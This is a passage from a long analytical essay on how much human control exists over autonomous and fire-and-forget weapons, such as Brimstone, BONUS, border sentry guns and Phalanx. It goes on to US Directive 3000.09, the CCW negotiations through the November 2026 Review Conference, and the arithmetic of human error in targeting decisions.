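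With the older TOW missile, the gunner has to keep the sight on the target until impact, which leaves time to steer away from a mistake but exposes the gunner to return fire. The Javelin is fire-and-forget, so its gunner can take cover at once but gives up those few seconds in which to veto the strike. Most soldiers would probably accept that loss for the added safety.

Brimstone, a British air-launched missile, is also fire-and-forget in its original form, but the aircraft's crew may not have seen the vehicle it hits. Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, quotes the Royal Air Force on the missile's two original modes. The pilot selects a target with the aircraft's sight in direct mode, but in indirect mode the targets and their position are not visible to the aircraft. According to the Washington think tank CSIS, the missile in indirect mode searches for vehicles in a designated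 "kill box", using a radar whose wavelength is short enough to produce detailed images for the recognition software.

Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, gives more detail about that search. Mulholland was a squadron leader responsible for weapons in an RAF squadron, and his briefing lists the settings for a shot: the target's position, the points at which the search starts and stops, the distance at which the missile destroys itself, and the attack mode. There were three attack modes:

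- In a point attack, all the missiles search the same area.
- In a column attack, a salvo of three or six missiles spreads itself along a line of vehicles, with each missile counting along to a different one.
- In an area attack, between three and twelve missiles search different patches of ground around one target position.

In the largest area attack, one position and one choice of mode can lead to attacks on up to twelve vehicles, and the crew may not have seen any of them. The settings still give people considerable influence. If the search starts beyond friendly troops and stops before a village, the missile shouldn't look for targets in either place. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that the operator has to assess beforehand whether civilians or friendly forces are in the search area. In terms of the four readings, the crew approves a description and a place, and has no veto afterwards.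 That approval can include informed judgement about the area if somebody has looked at it recently.

Mulholland reports that 21 of the 22 missiles fired in the RAF's trials hit their targets. That is an excellent result for guidance, but it is much weaker evidence that the missile would select the right target on a road with both military and civilian traffic.

Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that new rules of engagement made the original Brimstone missile unusable in Afghanistan. The rules required a person to watch the engagement until impact, and a school bus full of children looks much the same to the missile's radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. To meet an urgent British requirement, engineers added a small laser seeker to the nose, alongside the radar, and the dual-mode missile entered service in 2008. A person could now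 point a laser at one particular vehicle and keep it there.

Boulanin and Verbruggen, however, report that the missile's radar can reject buses, cars and buildings as invalid targets. The two accounts can both be true, because software that searches for the shape of an armoured vehicle may reject both the bus and the pickup. But an air force fighting insurgents in pickups needs to hit some unarmoured vehicles and spare others, depending on who is inside, and a better radar picture would not have shown that. The British therefore had a person choose the vehicle.

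The older way of using the missile is still available. The manufacturer MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) lists three modes: laser guidance for static targets that reflect little radar, laser and radar together for fast-moving targets in cluttered surroundings, and fire-and-forget against several targets at once. Think Defence adds that in October 2026 the British defence ministry announced clearances to use Brimstone 3 on the Protector, a remotely piloted aircraft whose crew watch live video much as a Reaper's do. The crew can have a veto after launch if they use the laser, but not if the shot is fire-and-forget, so calling the aircraft "remotely piloted" doesn't establish who controls the last part of an attack.

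BONUS, a Swedish and French artillery shell, searches for armoured vehicles without any link to an operator. A howitzer can fire it about 35 kilometres. Above the target area the shell releases two submunitions, which spin as they fall and scan the ground with infrared sensors and a laser. If a submunition detects something that matches an armoured vehicle, it fires a slug of metal through the target's roof. Otherwise it destroys itself.

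The last human decision is to fire the howitzer, and the gun crew never see the target. But that decision can still be quite specific, because each BONUS submunition scans at most about 32,000 square metres, roughly a circle 100 metres in radius. The farmland in the previous section's example, five kilometres on each side, is nearly 800 times as large. If a drone operator is watching three parked tanks and nothing else is within several hundred metres of them, firing BONUS at them comes close to approving an attack on those tanks.

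Once the tanks move, the approval determines less precisely what will be hit. A long-range shot takes more than a minute to arrive, and a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in a minute. By the time the submunitions arrive, the tank may be well outside the circle and another vehicle may have driven in.

### Sentry guns on borders

South Korea's SGR-A1, built by Samsung Techwin, is probably the most disputed sentry gun. The dispute is over whether it can fire without a person's command. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, writes that it can detect a person two miles away by day and one mile at night, issue a spoken warning, recognise raised hands as surrender, and fire a light machine gun at a range of up to 800 metres.

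Velez-Green thinks reliable reports indicate that Samsung's sentry gun can fire without a human decision. He starts with a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team that built it, that a human and not the robot should make "the ultimate decision about shooting". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot can make that decision. This is thin evidence, since an engineer could say the same of a gun with no automatic trigger. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research is more direct, and describes a fully automatic firing mode. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news outlets have also described the gun as autonomous, but their agreement adds little unless they had separate sources.

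Samsung denied more than once that the gun had an automatic mode. In 2007 the company insisted that a person must engage a key before pressing the "fire" button, and in 2010 a spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Velez-Green replies that even if the mode existed, neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit it because of the bad publicity. That is a reason to give the denials less weight, but it isn't evidence that the mode existed. Boulanin and Verbruggen, writing two years after Velez-Green, gave an account closer to Samsung's. They wrote that the gun could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control, and that each gun needed at least an operator and a commander.

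The sources also disagree about where the gun was used. Velez-Green writes that South Korea reportedly tested it in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas in 2010. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the 1953 armistice bars such weapons from the zone and nobody fielded the gun there, although the South Korean army deployed it experimentally in Afghanistan and Iraq. It had been retired by 2017. It is still unsettled whether the gun ever had an automatic mode.

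Velez-Green would accept such a mode on this border. He thinks it reasonable to presume that anyone who enters the zone is a combatant, because he describes it as heavily fortified and free of civilians, and most North Korean refugees have to travel through China. But the zone contains an inhabited South Korean village, Daeseong-dong, and not all refugees go through China. North Korean soldiers have occasionally defected across the zone on foot, and a gun that targeted every human would put such defectors at particular risk. Velez-Green also acknowledges that an operator with a veto could switch the gun off after it had shot the wrong person, but would probably not foresee the first mistake in time to prevent it.

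Speed is a weak argument for automatic fire against someone on foot. On open ground, a person the gun detects two miles away has to cover about 2,400 metres to come within its range. That takes nearly half an hour at a walk and about ten minutes at a run, enough time for an operator to look, speak to the person and telephone a superior. Velez-Green argues more convincingly that snipers leave little time to respond, and that several groups crossing at once could overwhelm operators who each watch several guns. Against those attacks, a defender who required approval for every shot might lose the position.

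DODAAM originally designed another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, to carry out every step without a person, including questioning and warning anyone it detected. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company then offered three modes. In the first, an operator has to enter a password to unlock the firing mechanism and then give the command to shoot. In the second, the gun acts alone but a supervisor can override it, and in the third, nobody supervises it in real time. DODAAM said that all its users had chosen the first mode.

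This is good evidence that buyers wanted human approval, although it comes from a company with an interest in reassuring people. It also shows that a catalogue can reveal little about how a weapon is used. Army Guide's product listing, *Super aEgis II Robot*, advertises "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety", which accurately describes the machine, but a reader who knew nothing else might conclude that armies were letting it shoot on its own.

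Israel's Sentry Tech guns stand on towers along the Gaza border. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes observers in a command centre who watch the border and activate the guns. According to the defence journalist Barbara Opall-Rome, cited by the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, the designers meant the system to run as a closed loop needing no human input. The army still required a commanding officer's approval before each shot, until it was satisfied with the sensors and with the training of the 19- and 20-year-old operators. Rafael, the manufacturer, emphasises that a human operator makes the final decision. Israeli sources say authorisation is complex but can take less than two minutes.

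On the Gaza border, as with the Super aEgis II, human approval appears to be required by a rule or a setting rather than by any limit of the machine. An army can relax such a rule without buying a new gun, and Opall-Rome's "until" suggests that the Gaza rule was provisional from the start.

### Phalanx and the seconds available

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that American and other navies use as a last defence against missiles. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its control system tests for a threat by calculating whether an object is approaching, whether it will hit the ship on its current path, and how fast it is moving. It engages only objects within a range of speeds that the crew can adjust. The test doesn't establish what the object is or whose it is. Guns of this type rarely have systems that interrogate an aircraft to find out whether it is friendly.

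Information about how crews use such guns is scarce, but Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-range defences normally fire on their own while a person supervises, because there is so little time to respond. A missile detected ten kilometres from a ship will arrive in about 33 seconds if it travels at 300 metres per second, and in 10 seconds at 1,000 metres per second.

A person has less time than that, because the gun must fire before the missile reaches the ship and the machinery needs time to respond:

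Time for a person = (detection distance − latest firing distance) ÷ missile speed − machine's response time

Suppose the gun must open fire when the missile is two kilometres away. The Rapier, a British air-defence missile, takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching, which is a rough guide to the response time. The slower missile covers the first eight kilometres in just under 27 seconds, which leaves about 21 seconds for a person. The faster one covers them in 8 seconds, which leaves 2 seconds.

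| Missile speed | Time to impact from 10 km | Time to reach 2 km | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 33 s | 27 s | 21 s |
| 1,000 m/s | 10 s | 8 s | 2 s |

In 21 seconds, a trained operator can look at a radar track, compare it with known flights and decide. If six missiles arrive together, the operator has three and a half seconds for each. With two seconds, an operator can react to an alarm but probably can't check anything. Requiring approval would then either delay the shot or lead the operator to approve every request.

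To give the operator 30 seconds against the faster missile, the ship would have to detect it 38 kilometres away. Better radar alone would not achieve this, because a missile flying five metres above the sea stays below the horizon of a radar 15 metres up until it is about 25 kilometres away. The ship would need an aircraft or another vessel to detect the missile sooner.

Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles just before they hit a tank, leave even less time for a person to intervene. An anti-tank missile fired from 400 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in 1.3 seconds. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified 17 models, all designed to handle everything from detection to interception without a person. The crew can switch the system off, but they can't realistically stop it from firing a particular shot.

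With these defences, the decision a person can make well is whether to turn on the automatic mode. A commander may have minutes or hours beforehand to find out which friendly aircraft, airliners or infantry are nearby. This takes real judgement about the situation and may be the best anyone can do against a fast missile, but it is different from judging the object that the gun destroys.

### The weapons compared

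This table has no column for presence because somebody designed, ordered or activated every weapon in it. The last column gives the most a person could judge if the crew had enough time and good information.

| Weapon and mode | Last human decision | Approval of this target | Veto after launch or activation | Possible informed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper with laser-guided missile | Keeping the laser on the target | Yes | Until the last seconds | About the target |
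| Small drone with target lock | Marking the target, if the link fails | Yes | While the link holds | About the target |
| Harpy | Launch | No | No | About the area and type of target |
| Javelin | Firing after lock-on | Yes | No | About the target |
| Brimstone, indirect radar mode | Launch | No | No | About the area and type of target |
| Brimstone, laser mode | Keeping the laser on the target | Yes | Until the last seconds | About the target |
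| BONUS | Firing the howitzer | Only if the target is still and alone | No | About a small area |
| Super aEgis II, first mode | Command to shoot | Yes | Operator can stop firing | About the target |
| Super aEgis II, supervised mode | Declining to override | No | Yes, if the supervisor is quick | About the area, and perhaps the target |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Activation, or declining to stop it | No | Yes, but for seconds at most | About the surrounding traffic |

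Approval and veto depend on different parts of a weapon's design. A person can approve a particular target if the weapon's sensors, or someone else's, show it before the shot. A veto requires a working link and enough time afterwards. With Javelin, a person can approve the target but can't veto the attack after launch, while a supervised Phalanx allows only a veto. A rule requiring only "a human in the loop" could therefore allow Javelin and rule out the Phalanx, or do the reverse, depending on whether it was meant to require approval or a veto.

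The table also contradicts two readings of the general claim that "a human always remains in the chain". The Harpy, which entered service about three decades ago, attacks without a person approving each target, and nobody can call off a Javelin's attack after launch. Neither weapon needs modern artificial intelligence to work this way.

### SIPRI's survey and the turrets built since

Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 survey covered 381 military systems with some autonomous function, of which 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were of unknown status. At least 154 used autonomy for some part of targeting. In 50 of those, the software only advised a person, who decided whether to attack. In another 31, the software served as an aid, but it was unclear whether the system could also attack alone. Forty-nine systems could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement.

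Most of the 49 were defences against incoming projectiles. At least 89 countries had automatic air defences. Autonomous weapons for attack were much rarer. The paper lists only four operational loitering munitions that could find and attack targets alone, all of them Israeli, and only three models of robotic sentry gun.

The figure of 49 is lower than the number of weapons that could hit something nobody had specifically chosen, because the survey left out guided munitions, including missiles, torpedoes and shells like BONUS, to keep the work manageable. The survey also describes loitering weapons as the only offensive type known to find and attack targets autonomously, yet it describes Brimstone as searching an area for a target type in much the same way. Counting such missiles would raise both the total and the number of offensive weapons in it.

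The survey is now nine years old, and armies have since installed several new kinds of turret. In 2024 the US military tested the Bullfrog, a machine gun that uses computer vision to aim at drones. In May 2025 Ukraine unveiled Sky Sentinel, a heavy machine gun that uses radar and AI. It shot down its first Shahed attack drone without human input. Each Sky Sentinel costs about $150,000, and a small town would need 10 to 30 of them. Both guns are more like the Phalanx than the SGR-A1 because they fire at uncrewed aircraft, although falling bullets and wreckage can still hit people on the ground.

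Newer Israeli guns aimed at people still seem to have an operator. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) describes soldiers in a guard tower who press a button to fire turrets at selected targets. The army said the system was a trial and fired only crowd-control weapons such as tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The National Interest's *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?* covers the Jaguar, an armed robotic vehicle. Its operator would ordinarily decide to fire by touching a screen, and the robot would then keep the gun on a moving target. An Israeli soldier says in a video that "there is always a person in the control room". For the Jaguar, that person may well approve each shot, which is much more control than just being in the room.

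In June 2026 Israel mounted machine guns on cranes in Gaza. *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (Carroll, 2026), citing human rights groups and local journalists, counts 23 cranes and describes the guns as remotely operated. If that is right, a person approves each burst, and an operator shot the civilians reported dead and wounded, either deliberately or by mistake. The word "automatic" in the headline *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans* (Mohanna and Bigot, 2026) usually describes a machine gun that keeps firing while someone holds the trigger, not one that chooses its own targets.

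A manufacturer's manual can show that a weapon has no link for calling it back, in which case a commander cannot veto the attack after launch. If the weapon has several modes, though, neither the manual nor a photograph of a crane can show which one a crew used on a given day. Finding out who made the last decision then requires records of the settings, the crew's orders or testimony from someone who was there.

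## What governments have written into policies and treaty texts

Governments decide which of a weapon's modes a crew may use, but armed forces usually keep the detailed orders secret. Governments publish more general documents, including policy directives, statements to the United Nations, and texts their diplomats have negotiated. These are good evidence of what a state will accept in public, but not of what its forces do, since an army can ignore a strict policy or follow stricter rules than it has published. They can still show whether the major military powers have promised that a person will approve each attack.

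### The American directive

The best-known national policy is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense first issued in November 2012. The central rule of its revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that developers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That wording permits a wide range of arrangements. A weapon can allow judgement without anyone exercising it. "Commanders and operators" includes a general who planned the operation the day before as well as the person at the console. The judgement is over "the use of force", which need not mean each attack or target. The directive's glossary defines "operator" but not "appropriate".

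The vagueness is reasonable because one fixed standard could not suit every case. The crew of a Phalanx has far less time to judge a missile than a guard has to judge someone walking towards a border post. The weakness is that the department that wants the weapon also decides what level of judgement is appropriate for it.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Much of the document explains how officials can get permission to develop and field autonomous weapons, and requiring a person to approve each attack would rule out those weapons. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the message at the revision's release was that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon system.

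The directive doesn't clearly require a veto either. "Operator-supervised" weapons, which let someone step in and end an attack, are only one kind of autonomous weapon it covers. Some other provisions come close to a veto. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, and the Pentagon's AI principles call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But if a weapon cannot keep to the time and area its commander intended, it may either get input from an operator or end the attack by itself. A munition that has lost its radio link can therefore comply with that rule by ending its attack.

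### Which weapons need senior approval

The main safeguard for most autonomous weapons is a review by three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

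In the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the intended time and area, and that its targeting method accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who tries to fool the weapon. Before the weapon is fielded, they need proof that the training and controls work, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it does something unintended.

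Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt when they defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones from objects such as incoming missiles. This last exemption covers only "materiel targets", so a sentry gun that fired on people by itself would need the review even with a supervisor watching.

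The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons therefore matters. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that when the seeker switches on, only the selected targets are in its view.

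The same missile can change category with the way a crew uses it. If Brimstone were an American weapon, firing it at a column that a drone was watching would probably be semi-autonomous use. Firing it into a kill box to find whatever armour was there would be autonomous. Applied to weapons like those in the previous section, the definitions give roughly these results:

| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review? | Must a person select the target? |
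|---|---|---|---|
| Javelin fired at one tank | Semi-autonomous | No | Yes |
| Phalanx defending a crewed ship | Operator-supervised autonomous | No | No |
| Sentry gun firing on people, supervised | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes | No |
| Munition like the Harpy, searching for radars | Autonomous | Yes | No |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | No | No |

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not remove the basic design rule or the duty to obey the law of war. The directive does not require anyone to publish approvals or waivers, so an outsider cannot tell from it how often officials have allowed a weapon that selects its own targets.

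The directive does not guarantee that review will eliminate mistakes. Its list of possible causes of failure begins with human error and also includes software faults, jamming and decoys. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defence 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon appeared not to have published a revised text. Tan quotes the memorandum's stated aim, to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI across intelligence and warfighting domains", and adds that the directive's definitions had already entered public debate, including the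 February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons.

### From "human-machine interaction" to "control and human judgment"

States in the CCW negotiate by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a text. Any wording they agree on is therefore roughly what the most reluctant of them will accept.

Governments disagreed about human control from early on. In 2019 the CCW's group of governmental experts completed a list of eleven guiding principles, which SIPRI reprinted in its yearbook. *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that wants these weapons banned, describes the United States, France, Russia and Britain as objecting to every reference to human control. They accepted "consideration of the human element" instead, and the principle that the experts added that year is about "human-machine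 interaction".

In 2023 the parties asked the experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In other words, the experts were to draft the contents of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft that he kept revising, known as the rolling text. By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and the measures by which states should ensure it:

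- A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, for example by learning as it operates.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
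- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

This is close to the control before launch that Wood defends. Because of the "and/or", a weapon with a self-destruct timer would satisfy that measure even if nobody could call it back. The draft also gave no figures, so a crew planning to search a square of farmland for twenty minutes could not have used it to determine whether the square was too big.

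At the last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records why Israel and Britain supported the change. Israel's delegate said that the original phrase, as a single concept, invited people to read it as continuing human control over the weapon while it operates. Israel wanted room for judgement that people exercise through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses, and that human judgement in applying the law is what matters.

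A proposed edit would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this implied constant human control and so contradicted the notion of autonomy. Its example was air defence against threats that arrive in seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully.

Not all supporters of stricter rules wanted constant control either. The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. For the ICRC, this meant that limits on target, time and area were all necessary, though their details could vary. Canada's delegate replied that the measures should depend on context and were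 not all required together. Bangladesh's delegate worried that expressions such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional, and that "indirect" control could let human involvement become remote or merely procedural.

The dispute in Geneva was mostly about whether limits set before launch should be compulsory and how strict they should be. Even the stricter side did not propose requiring a person to approve every target.

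The experts adopted their report, formally dated 4 September, by consensus. In den Bosch presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains a transcript. He said the report includes a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Italy's delegate said people can exercise them "directly or indirectly". If indirect control is enough, a commander who sets a munition's search area and time limit could count as controlling it, even if nobody sees what it hits.

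### The definition in paragraph 25

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" and "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The engagement happens "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Under the experts' definition, a weapon must identify, select and engage a target. An earlier draft said "identify and/or select" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Under the later wording, a small drone probably falls outside the definition if its pilot marks a vehicle and its software only follows it, because a person made the selection.

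The words "capable of" widen the definition again. Before the adoption, the chair stated on the record that they apply to everything after them, so the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. The group had considered and rejected proposals to define the weapons by purpose or primary function. The Super aEgis II sentry gun would therefore seem to qualify even in the mode that waits for an operator's command. The Phalanx probably would too, since it could shoot down an aircraft with people on board.

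The same reasoning applies to the odd phrase about loss of life. Read literally, the definition might exclude a munition that destroys an unattended radar, because it kills nobody. Negotiators had argued about lethality in 2025, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes, and a draft from that year stated that a system is not excluded because it is used without killing anyone. On the chair's account, a system capable of killing is included when a force uses it.

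The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a "specific group of targets". A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class, and it selects which objects in that class to attack, the weapon remains within the definition. The Pentagon draws nearly the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. BONUS shells fired at three parked tanks that a drone is watching would have a specific group as their target, while a Harpy looking for any radar of a certain type would have only a class.

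EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, criticizes the phrase "operating together". A June 2026 draft, quoted in a working paper by Sari (2026), had referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that helps a weapon but isn't necessary to it, such as a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The chair thought "operating together" meant the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one sensor may find the target, another confirm it and a third machine fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. On a literal reading, any component that *could* contribute might be part of an autonomous weapon and need a legal review.

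This could make the definition unwieldy, but armies are building such networks, and CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat a whole kill chain as a weapon system. A definition limited to the munition would not cover software that picked the target elsewhere. The wider definition would still leave open whether a person who approved the target far from the munition was "operating the system".

### What negotiators removed, and what Türkiye put on record

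Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final report dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The scope also narrowed from all international law to international humanitarian law, the law of war. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says "certain states, including Russia and the United States" insisted on these changes to widely supported provisions.

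Comparing the text with the December 2025 draft shows some of these losses. That draft required states to take its rules into account in design and development and called for "due regard for ethical considerations". The narrowing may be slightly less than Human Rights Watch suggests, since the chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", could include more than humanitarian law. Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", but did not name those delegations.

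The deletions matter for control because some concerned what an operator can know. A person cannot make an informed judgement about a weapon whose behaviour is unpredictable or impossible to explain, however carefully the chain of command is designed. France's delegate listed further gaps, including the lack of limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Without such limits, a weapon could carry out a different search from the one its commander approved. The American delegate was much more positive, praising "tremendous progress" on the human element and saying that the group had simply needed more time on issues such as modified weapons.

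Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating how it understood the text. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law, and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Under this reading, a machine could act autonomously within mission parameters that a person had authorised earlier. Türkiye added that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument.

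A statement like this doesn't change the report or bind other states. But Türkiye's position on constant control was much the same as Singapore's, and even the ICRC did not insist on direct control of the weapon. Unlike the ICRC, Türkiye also opposed any binding rules on what people must do instead.

### British, Chinese and Russian positions

By September 2026 Russia was using the language of human control that it had resisted in 2019. Its delegate called human control important for ensuring compliance with the law of war, but said that each state should decide its "specific forms and methods". Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

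Britain has moved further, supporting a structure in the drafting debate that connects the law, the person who must apply it, and the measures that put that person's judgement into effect. It resisted tying responsibility to one moment in a weapon's life, a position that resembles Ekelhof's view that control is distributed across an organisation. Britain welcomed the report and wanted a mandate that built on it, but did not join the 50 states that called for negotiations in October.

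China's position is harder to describe because its delegate spoke briefly. The delegate welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention, and hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate. This was more supportive of new rules than Russia's statement, but the delegate did not commit to a binding treaty or say what a human operator must do.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

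Support for negotiations grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW, a majority.

On 22 October 2026, an Ireland-led group of 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, proposed a timetable for negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, describes 25 days of negotiation in 2027, ending with a draft protocol for that year's annual meeting. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those against such a timetable. Just before the conference, Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia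 to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, had expected Russia and the United States to resist.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and was disrupted immediately. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) attributes the disruption to a dispute over observers' rights. The talks went on through the last night and ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. By then, an overwhelming majority of the states present wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), again following the *Guardian*.

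*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open. Accounts differ on how far the United States was responsible. The *Guardian* report stressed Russian objections, while Løvold's headline and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blame both countries. The United States had opposed a binding mandate beforehand, but it was Russia that refused the word "negotiate".

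A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a treaty. The UN's cybercrime treaty came from a committee instructed to "elaborate" a convention. This mandate, however, specifies only "an instrument", which could be a political declaration. It still goes slightly further than in 2023, when the parties asked only for elements of an instrument.

Opponents of a treaty point out that the law of war already applies to every weapon. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States largely favours letting states impose their own controls in line with that law. At the September meeting, the American delegate asked for several years of expert work on how existing rules apply, with states voluntarily sharing their practice. India warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research, and said states have different "security realities". Japan and South Korea stressed the need to keep the major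 powers in the process.

Austria answered that national approaches would multiply and undermine the law, and that another mandate for discussion would not settle what the experts had failed to settle. South Africa found it difficult to justify returning to deliberation after more than a decade of it. The ICRC wants a treaty to go beyond the report. ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would exclude objects such as houses, which become military objectives only through their use or location and may have lost that status by the time a weapon strikes them.

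The opponents are right that existing law already applies to these weapons. It forbids indiscriminate attacks whether a person or a program selects the target. But it doesn't specify how large an area or how long a search one human decision can cover, and states with different interests will answer that differently. Voluntary exchanges might narrow the differences over time, but they would do little about a state that preferred not to share its practice.

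The argument about the major powers is stronger. The states most eager for a treaty are mostly not the leading makers of these weapons, and rules that Russia, the United States and Israel reject would leave much of the problem unaddressed. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of those three states can block new rules there. Some governments may therefore seek a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with anti-personnel mines. In 1997, disappointed with what the CCW had produced, they agreed a ban that neither the United States nor Russia has joined.

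## What safety theory says about whether human error is inevitable

In its directive, the Pentagon asks developers to make failures rarer, not to eliminate them. Most people would agree that human error is inevitable, but they may mean different things. Some mean that somebody will make a mistake if there are enough decisions, which follows from simple arithmetic. Others mean that every complex system will eventually fail badly, which researchers have disputed since the 1980s. People also use the phrase to suggest, falsely, that nobody can lower the rate of error.

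### Rare errors over many decisions

Suppose that an operator makes the wrong decision about a target once in 1,000 times, and that each decision is independent of the others. This figure is invented, like all the error rates in the worked examples below. If p is the chance of an error in one decision, then over n decisions:

Chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each decision independently has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Over 10,000 decisions it is more than 99.9%. An army that makes enough decisions about targets will therefore almost certainly make some wrong ones, unless its operators' error rate is exactly zero.

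If better screens and training reduce the error rate to one in 10,000, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions falls from 63% to under 10%. Over 10,000 decisions, an error is still more likely than not, but the expected number falls from ten to about one. That is a large improvement for the people near the targets, even though error remains inevitable.

### Slips, mistakes and latent conditions

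How to lower the error rate depends on the kind of error. The psychologist James Reason defined error as "the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal" (quoted in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*). A plan can fail because someone carries it out wrongly or because the plan itself was wrong. An operator who means to mark the left-hand vehicle but touches the right-hand one has made a *slip*. One who forgets to pass on a warning at the end of a shift has had a *lapse*. In a *mistake*, the operator does what she intended but the plan is wrong, as when she marks a bulldozer because she believes it is a tank. A larger button might prevent the slip but would not prevent the mistake.

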